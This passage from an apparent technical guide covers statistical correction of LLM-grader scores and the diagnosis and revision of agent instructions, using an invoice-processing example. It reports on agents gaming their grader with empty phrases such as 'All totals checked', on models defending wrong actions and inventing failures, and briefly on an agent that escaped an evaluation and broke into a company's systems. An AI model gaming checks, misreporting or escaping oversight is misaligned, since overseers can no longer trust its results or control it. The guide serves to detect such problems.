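In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The grader in that example has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and passes 30% of outputs. The case is unusually favourable because these figures give a corrected pass rate of zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the grader passed 50% of outputs, the same formula would give an interval about 21 points wide.

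The mix of labelled outputs also matters. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the invoice example needs roughly equal numbers of good and failing outputs. If the grader passed 90% of outputs, the labelled set would need four to five times as many good outputs as failing ones, because errors on good outputs would then affect the score more.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the score without calculating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine a few reliable measurements with many predictions. For a pass rate, the method is:

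PPI estimate = grader's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + (human pass rate − grader's pass rate) on the labelled outputs

Suppose the grader passes 65% of a large set of spreadsheets. On a separate random sample of 100, the grader passes 62 and the accountant passes 57. The grader's pass rate is 5 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 60%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how far the estimate relies on the grader:

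PPI++ estimate = human pass rate on the labelled outputs + *λ* × (grader's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − grader's pass rate on the labelled outputs)

With *λ* = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with *λ* = 0 the grader has no effect. The best *λ* for the invoice grader is about 0.79, which gives 57% + 0.79 × 3%, or 59.4%. The grader passed a smaller share of the accountant's 100 outputs than it did overall, so that sample seems to have been slightly harder than average. PPI++ raises the human score to allow for this.

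*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples with an imperfect grader, PPI gives narrower intervals than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. PPI++ with the best *λ* gives even narrower intervals. The table applies the paper's formulas to a true pass rate of 60%, with 100 randomly chosen labels and unlimited independent graded outputs.

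| Method | Invoice grader (95% sensitivity, 80% specificity) | Weak grader (60% for both) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±7.9 points | ±48.0 points |
| PPI | ±6.4 points | ±12.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.1 points | ±9.4 points |

With the weak grader, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, while the other two corrections do worse than ignoring the grader. Even the good grader narrows the interval only from 9.6 to 6.1 points, about as much as labelling another 150 outputs would.

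Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and kept human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or roughly 40 to 50 per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity and specificity correction. The uncorrected verdicts were sometimes so biased that their interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 repetitions. These graders were too weak to add useful information, since by the usual formula the human labels alone would give an interval of about 25 points.

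Lee and colleagues found a similar result with seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where using the human labels directly was more precise than using them to correct any of the graders. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, a corrected GPT-4.1-mini did better than the labels alone. A team should make this comparison before building a correction into its pipeline, because a random sample of human labels sometimes gives the best estimate on its own.

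To compare two versions with PPI, the accountant can label both versions' outputs on the same randomly chosen tasks. The company then applies the first formula to the differences between versions rather than to the pass rates. This accounts for any difference in how the grader treats the two versions and keeps the advantage of pairing. Fiedler found that PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the most dependable method across the four subjects. If both models share one set of labels, PPI++ reduces to the sensitivity and specificity correction and loses its advantage.

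### When a correction fails

The first danger is a grader close to chance. As the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 100%, *J* approaches zero and the correction magnifies small errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a grader better than random guessing. In Fiedler's law questions, *J* was only 0.14 on Gemma's answers and 0.18 on Qwen's. The grader passed 72% of Gemma's answers although only 33% were right, and the corrected interval ran from zero to 65%. PPI++ gave a narrower interval of 29% to 45%, but it can also fail when the grader is poor. In biology, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

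A correction also fails if the labels come from a different kind of output. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the labelled set contains more failures than the real runs, provided the grader's error rates on good and failing outputs are the same in both. PPI, however, needs the labelled set to be a random sample of the outputs it is scoring. If the company used a set of 50 good and 50 failing spreadsheets, its grader would pass 57.5% of them on average, which is 7.5 points above the true 50%. PPI would then lower the observed 65% to 57.5% instead of 60%.

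Neither method can correct the score if the labels came from plain spreadsheets and the new version's polish has changed the grader's behaviour. This mismatch sometimes produces an impossible result. If the grader passed only 15% of outputs, a specificity of 80% would imply a true pass rate of −7%, because the grader should have passed about 20% even if every output were bad. Chance can cause a small negative value, but a large one suggests that the measured error rates don't apply to these outputs.

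When an agent is good, the most likely problem is having too few labelled failures. If the accountant had labelled 50 good spreadsheets but only 10 failing ones, the labels would contribute ±14.1 points of uncertainty to the corrected 60%, compared with ±7.6 for 50 failing ones. If the grader happened to catch all 10, the company would calculate a specificity of 100% and correct for no false passes. With so few failures, the company should collect more or report the accountant's own pass rate on a random sample, with its wider interval.

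## Explaining the results and improving the agent

Even a corrected score doesn't show the invoice company why the new instructions did better or what to change next. In skill-creator, the analyser addresses these questions by writing notes on the pooled results and, as a separate job, explaining why one version won a comparison.

### Patterns that averages hide

For the notes, Public Agent Wiki's copy of the instructions has the analyser go through the pooled results one assertion at a time.

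| Result across the trials | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Always passes in both versions | The assertion is too weak to separate them |
| Always fails in both versions | The assertion is broken, or the work is beyond the model |
| Passes with the skill and fails without it | The skill helps |
| Fails with the skill and passes without it | The skill does harm |
| Changes from trial to trial | The agent or the assertion is unstable |

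The analyser then looks for tasks that are unusually hard or unstable, and for extra time, tokens or tool calls, including single runs that distort an average. For the invoice agent, it might write:

```json
[
  "'A spreadsheet exists' passes in all 300 trials, so it does not separate the versions",
  "Task 14 (an invoice in two currencies) passes 1 of 3 trials with the old instructions and 2 of 3 with the new ones",
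  "The ledger search is missing from 21 of 150 trials with the old instructions and 6 of 150 with the new ones",
  "The new instructions use 38% more tokens per trial; one trial of task 31 used ten times the average"
]
```

Anthropic points out that if the model passes the tests without the skill, it may no longer need the skill, and the team can retire it.

The instructions forbid the analyser from guessing at causes here, which is sensible because it receives the results and the skill but no transcripts. However, one of the sample notes in the instructions breaks this rule by attributing higher token use to "script output parsing".

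Some of the patterns will be due to chance. Suppose 20 of the 50 invoice tasks succeed half the time under both versions. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all three trials with one version and failing all three with the other. The analyser then has a 47% chance of finding at least one task where the choice of version seems to determine the result. The company should rerun any such task before drawing conclusions from it.

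### Explaining why one version won

In its other job, the analyser scores from 1 to 10 how closely each agent followed its instructions, then lists the winner's strengths, the loser's weaknesses and the edits it suggests. Suppose the old invoice instructions tell the agent to read every invoice twice, and the new ones leave that line out. On a task with a damaged scan, the comparator prefers the old version's output because its note is clearer. The analyser's report, shortened, might read:

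```json
{
  "winner_strengths": [
    "Tells the agent to read every invoice twice, which led to a clearer note about invoice 1190"
  ],
  "loser_weaknesses": [
    "Has no second reading, so the agent did not explain what was missing"
  ],
  "improvement_suggestions": [
    {
      "priority": "high",
      "category": "instructions",
      "suggestion": "Add 'Read every invoice twice before entering it'",
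      "expected_impact": "Would prevent unclear notes about unreadable totals"
    }
  ]
}
```

This kind of diagnosis can work. Anthropic's PDF skill used to misplace text on forms without fillable fields. Tests isolated the failure, and Anthropic fixed it by using the coordinates of text already on the page to position new text. The cause was specific, and anyone could check it by running the form again.

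The early cycle in skills.sh's copy gives the analyser much less evidence. Three executors run each version, but the analyser reads only the first transcript for each. The cycle also seems to apply the edits to the wrong version. The analyser writes them for the losing skill, but the coordinator applies them to a copy of the current best version, which is the winner. In the invoice example, the coordinator would add a line that the old instructions already contain.

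### How a chance verdict becomes a permanent edit

Now suppose the second reading makes no difference, and both versions produce a clear note 80% of the time.

1. In one trial with the new instructions, the agent happens to write a vague note.
2. The comparators judge that trial against a good one from the old version and choose the old version. They are right about these two outputs, but the versions are equally good.
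3. The analyser learns that the old version won, finds the missing line and blames it.
4. The coordinator adds the line. The agent now reads every PDF twice, which costs more and helps nobody.
5. In the next trial the note is clear, as it would have been 80% of the time anyway. The edit appears to have worked, so it stays.

The analyser's report format has no way to record that one output may have won by chance. The winner must be A or B, and there is no field for "no real difference". One guideline tells the analyser to consider whether the weakness caused the worse output or is incidental, but the analyser can seldom tell from a single pair of transcripts.

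Models readily give reasons when asked. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models were asked to explain actions that were demonstrably wrong, and all three usually defended them. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20, and Gemini justified 19, but the samples are too small to rank the models.

A model tends to detect when what it is told contradicts the record. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a pilot in which DeepSeek-V3 chose between two answers and the experimenter then praised it for choosing the other one. The model detected 99 of 100 swaps. In the case it missed, its preference had been weak, and it made up reasons for the answer it had rejected. The analyser can't detect a chance verdict this way, because the comparator's written reasons always agree with the verdict, even when chance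 decided it.

The wording of a request can also lead a model to invent failures. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) set up a test in which the supposed failure had never occurred, so the right response was to change nothing. When a model proposed a single change, it invented failures only if three conditions were all present: the data contained a pattern that looked like a rule, the set of rules was open-ended, and the instruction implied that something had failed. In a cycle that could only add rules, the invented fixes appeared even without that instruction, and they stayed. Skill-creator's analyser starts from a similar assumption, since it is instructed to find what held the loser back.

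*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) has the best measurement on current models. It uses 256 invented recurring jobs, each with two tools and a long log showing that one was clearly more reliable. In a scripted run, an agent chose the more reliable tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model, which could see the whole log, then chose a tool for the next run. The table shows how often it chose the less reliable tool.

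| Model | With an irrelevant note | With the lesson | Neutral instruction that allows "no change" | Lesson writer told to judge the decision, not the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
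| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the chance failure, so a careful model may avoid the error. Part of the average effect is also defensible, because the effect was more than four times as large in jobs where the log didn't state that failures were independent, and in those jobs a recent failure could indicate a real fault. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no harmful effect.

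These were invented jobs with one lesson and one choice, and Nakayashiki doesn't estimate how often real agents meet such situations. But an analyser with one transcript from each side may well do worse than his models, because they had a log that contained the right answer and it has none.

### Checking an explanation before acting on it

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the comparison before asking for an explanation. The company could run 20 new pairs of trials and call the analyser only if one version wins at least 15. If the two versions were equally good, a given version would win that many about 2% of the time.

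The explanation should then predict something that the company hasn't yet observed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that tests explanations of model behaviour in this way. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and gave the wrong range for its results. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names had misled it, so renaming them should remove the error. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named `a` and `b`.

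Karvonen and colleagues run 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, at a cost of about $1 to $2. They still don't treat the resulting explanations as true, because many are compelling but probably partly wrong, and rely on the measured results instead.

If a second reading makes notes clearer, deleting the line about it from the old instructions should make their notes worse on new damaged scans. The company can also run the analyser a second time with the other version named as the winner. It would have to leave out the comparator's file for this test, since the analyser would probably notice that the file contradicts the named winner. If both reports are equally confident, neither report should count as evidence.

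Finally, the company should test the edit alone, against the same instructions without it, on tasks that didn't suggest it, and remove it if it brings no measurable gain. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that revise their own instructions and tools, warns that fixes written after single failures pile up until the instruction file contradicts itself. One failed run mixes random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern, with real defects, and nobody can tell them apart by reading that run alone.

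*Self-Harness* (2026) has a more cautious design. The model that proposes edits receives failure patterns that recur across tasks, a record of the behaviour it must preserve and a summary of earlier edits. Each edit may change only what its target requires. Skill-creator's analyser would benefit from the same material, most of which is already in the notes from its other job.

### How well models locate a failure

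To explain a failed run, an analyser has to find where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test of this ability that uses failed runs by teams of agents, labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Judges were better at finding the exact step when they read a run one piece at a time, but seeing the whole run made them better at naming the agent. The paper reported step accuracies of only 25.5% on one part of the data and 8.8% on the other.

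Newer models do better but still miss most of the harder cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on short runs, averaging 9 steps, and long ones, averaging 29.

| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |
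| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 62% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 68% |

The percentages match a test of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so on long runs the best and worst results for finding the right step differ by only four runs.

A model can also score well on such tests without reading the runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always choosing the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time on its customer service runs. Most of those agents had given up, and the labelling convention places that kind of failure near the end of the run.

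Naagarajan and Streif also checked by replay whether each failure had a decisive step. A program looked for the earliest database change after which the correct final state was out of reach, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). If the invoice agent stops after four of five invoices, for example, no single step caused the failure, and an analyser that names one is wrong. They recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that ignores the content. On failures where the agent gave up, the methods they tested did no better than that rule.

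TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, is more demanding. The judge must give the location and type of each of 841 labelled errors in 148 runs. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 whole runs to read. Only 29% of the places it flagged in research runs contained a labelled error, and only 7% in programming runs, which are much longer. When their system had the same model judge each model call and tool call separately, the figures rose to 82% and 86%.

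That is a strong argument for checking a run in pieces, but the measure counts only what the judge flagged, so it leaves out any errors the judge missed. Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, which makes evaluation software. Checking in pieces can also miss problems. In their example, an agent had to find two figures in a video and invented them. Checks of single steps caught the invented figures and a badly formed tool call, but only a check of the whole run revealed that the agent had kept repeating failed searches.

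On very long runs, the judge settles on a plausible cause before it has read most of the evidence. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. After a judge answered, they told it three more times to challenge its answer and look at evidence it hadn't read. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.8's score for naming the cause rose from 0.47 to 0.61. When it was only asked to reconsider, it scored 0.48. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.36 to 0.57 with either instruction.

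The same pressure to keep searching hurt results on short runs. Once GPT-5.5 had nothing left to read, it abandoned correct answers, and its score on Who&When fell from 0.52 to 0.44. On TRAIL, a majority vote over four separate answers did worse than a single answer. Using a larger model didn't help much either, since Claude Sonnet 5 matched the more expensive Claude Fable 5 when both had to keep searching.

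Locating a fault is far easier when there is exactly one and the run is short. In Mohammadi's planted-fault test, the step-checking judge named the exact step for 84% of the faults it detected. The invoice company should expect accuracy between that figure and the results on long runs. It can have a person start reading at the named step, or it can correct that step, replay the rest of the run and check whether the spreadsheet is correct.

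### Searching a whole set of transcripts

The tools Docent and Inspect Scout use a model to search many transcripts for a behaviour the team describes. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also used models in the scans that found cheating, and people checked the results. A team can use such a search to count how often a suspected cause occurs, instead of relying on one memorable run.

The search can also show that the agent wasn't at fault. Raj and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 which of their 50 failures came from defects in the benchmark, such as a grader that contradicted the instructions. On a single reading, it found only 5% of the defects. After one prompt to keep searching, it found half, and every defect it reported was real. A system built to audit benchmarks found 83%, but only about half of its reports were correct. A team with little time to check reports would prefer Opus 4.8 with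 the extra prompt, while a team about to publish a benchmark would prefer the auditing system.

People may also need more than one reading. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators worked through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each new pass they found evidence they had missed before.

### The best of five equal versions

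After several rounds of edits, the company will probably keep the version with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because each score depends on both quality and luck, and the version with the highest score is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

Suppose five versions all have a true pass rate of 70%, and each measured rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, or about 6 points. The highest-scoring version will therefore score about 76% on average, even though none of the edits improved the agent.

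| Equal versions tried | Average inflation of the best score | With a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 standard errors | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 standard errors | 9.3 points |

The inflation is smaller if the versions run on the same tasks, because an easy set raises all the scores and doesn't affect which version is chosen. If half of the variance is shared, the inflation from choosing among five versions falls to about 4 points, which is still as large as many of the improvements a team hopes to find.

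### Tasks held back from the revisions

The remedy is to score the chosen version again on tasks that influenced neither the edits nor the choice. Luck in the earlier trials doesn't affect the new ones, so a version that is really no better will fall back to about 70%.

Skill-creator holds tasks back only when it tunes a skill's description. It uses 60% of the sample requests (12 out of 20, for example) to suggest revisions and keeps the other 40% for testing. It tries up to five rounds and keeps the description that scores best on the test requests, to avoid choosing one that merely fits the requests used for revision.

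But the chosen description's score is the highest of several, so it tends to overstate performance. If five descriptions each handled 80% of requests correctly and their errors were independent, the best score on eight requests would average about 95%. The overstatement is smaller in practice because the errors are partly shared, but the program's final figure still shouldn't be used to estimate performance. The user needs a third set of requests that the program has never seen.

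Anthropic reports that this tuning improved triggering for five of its six public document skills. If each skill had been as likely to get worse as better, five or more would have improved about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the tuning works. The announcement doesn't give the size of the gains.

The main improvement cycle has no held-out tasks. It reruns the test cases that prompted the edits, although the instructions tell the coordinator to generalise from feedback and to try a larger set at the end. The invoice company could use 30 of its 50 tasks for revisions and 20 for choosing between versions, then write new tasks for a final comparison with the original instructions. If the analyser reads transcripts from the new tasks, they become part of the revision set and the company needs others for the final comparison.

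### Assertions that change midway

When the coordinator tightens weak assertions between rounds, as in the early skill-creator cycle, the tests improve, but the earlier scores can no longer be compared with later ones.

Suppose version 1 passes 90% of its assertions. The grader then points out that "a spreadsheet exists" proves nothing, and the coordinator replaces it with a check of every total. Version 2 passes 80% of the revised assertions, which looks like a decline. But when the company regrades version 1's stored spreadsheets against the same revised assertions, version 1 passes only 70%, so version 2 is better.

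The cycle's stopping rules also depend on these numbers, so changing an assertion can end the cycle at the wrong time. The coordinator should number each set of assertions, store that number with every score, and regrade all earlier versions, including the baseline, after each change. If a new assertion needs evidence that nobody saved, the company has to run the old versions again.

Someone who writes an assertion after reading one version's output may describe what that version happens to do well. An accountant who hasn't seen either version's output should approve the wording.

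### Fitting the agent to its grader

Held-out tasks don't protect against a grader's own mistakes, because the same grader marks them. Take the grader from the earlier example, with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and an agent whose spreadsheets are good 60% of the time. The observed pass rate is 65%. The company tries two edits:

- One makes the agent more accurate, so that 68% of its spreadsheets are good. The observed rate rises to 71%.
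- The other adds the sentence "All totals checked" to every note. It improves nothing, but it gets a quarter of the failures that the grader used to catch past it. The observed rate rises to 73%.

If the improvement cycle keeps whichever version scores higher, it will keep an empty sentence that raises the grader's score, and that version will also score higher on new tasks. Over many rounds, edits that exploit the grader accumulate even if nobody intends them to.

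Training a model against a judge applies the same pressure thousands of times. Wang and colleagues, who tested judges on smartphone tasks, also trained a small agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. They trained four versions that differed only in the source of reward, then used a rule-based checker to measure how often each one really succeeded.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Share of its passes that were right | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
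|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Training on rewards from a judge only 2.4 points less accurate than the checker produced an agent that scored 9 points lower on the easy tasks than one trained on the checker's rewards. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the checker also graded the test, and the agent trained on its rewards could have learned its quirks.

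GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but Qwen passed more failures, and the agent trained with it did slightly worse. That would make sense if rewarding wrong behaviour does more damage than withholding a deserved reward. But the evidence is thin. The easy-task results come from the best point in each training run, and the two agents tied across all tasks at the end of training. The experiment also covers only one small model and one judging method.

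The invoice company can detect this kind of fitting by having the accountant read a random sample of the spreadsheets the grader passed in each round, without telling the accountant which round each came from. If the grader's pass rate climbs while the accountant rejects a larger share of the spreadsheets it passed, the edits are probably fitting the instructions to the grader. The sample has to be fairly large, because a rise from 4 rejections in 30 to 9 in 30 could be chance. For the final comparison with the original instructions, the company should also use a grader that wasn't used during the revisions.

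Skill-creator's September design rightly includes a person in every round, but its instructions treat an empty comment box as approval. If a user gets tired after ten spreadsheets and skips the other twenty, the coordinator counts those twenty as approved. A required "looks good" button for each output would fix this.
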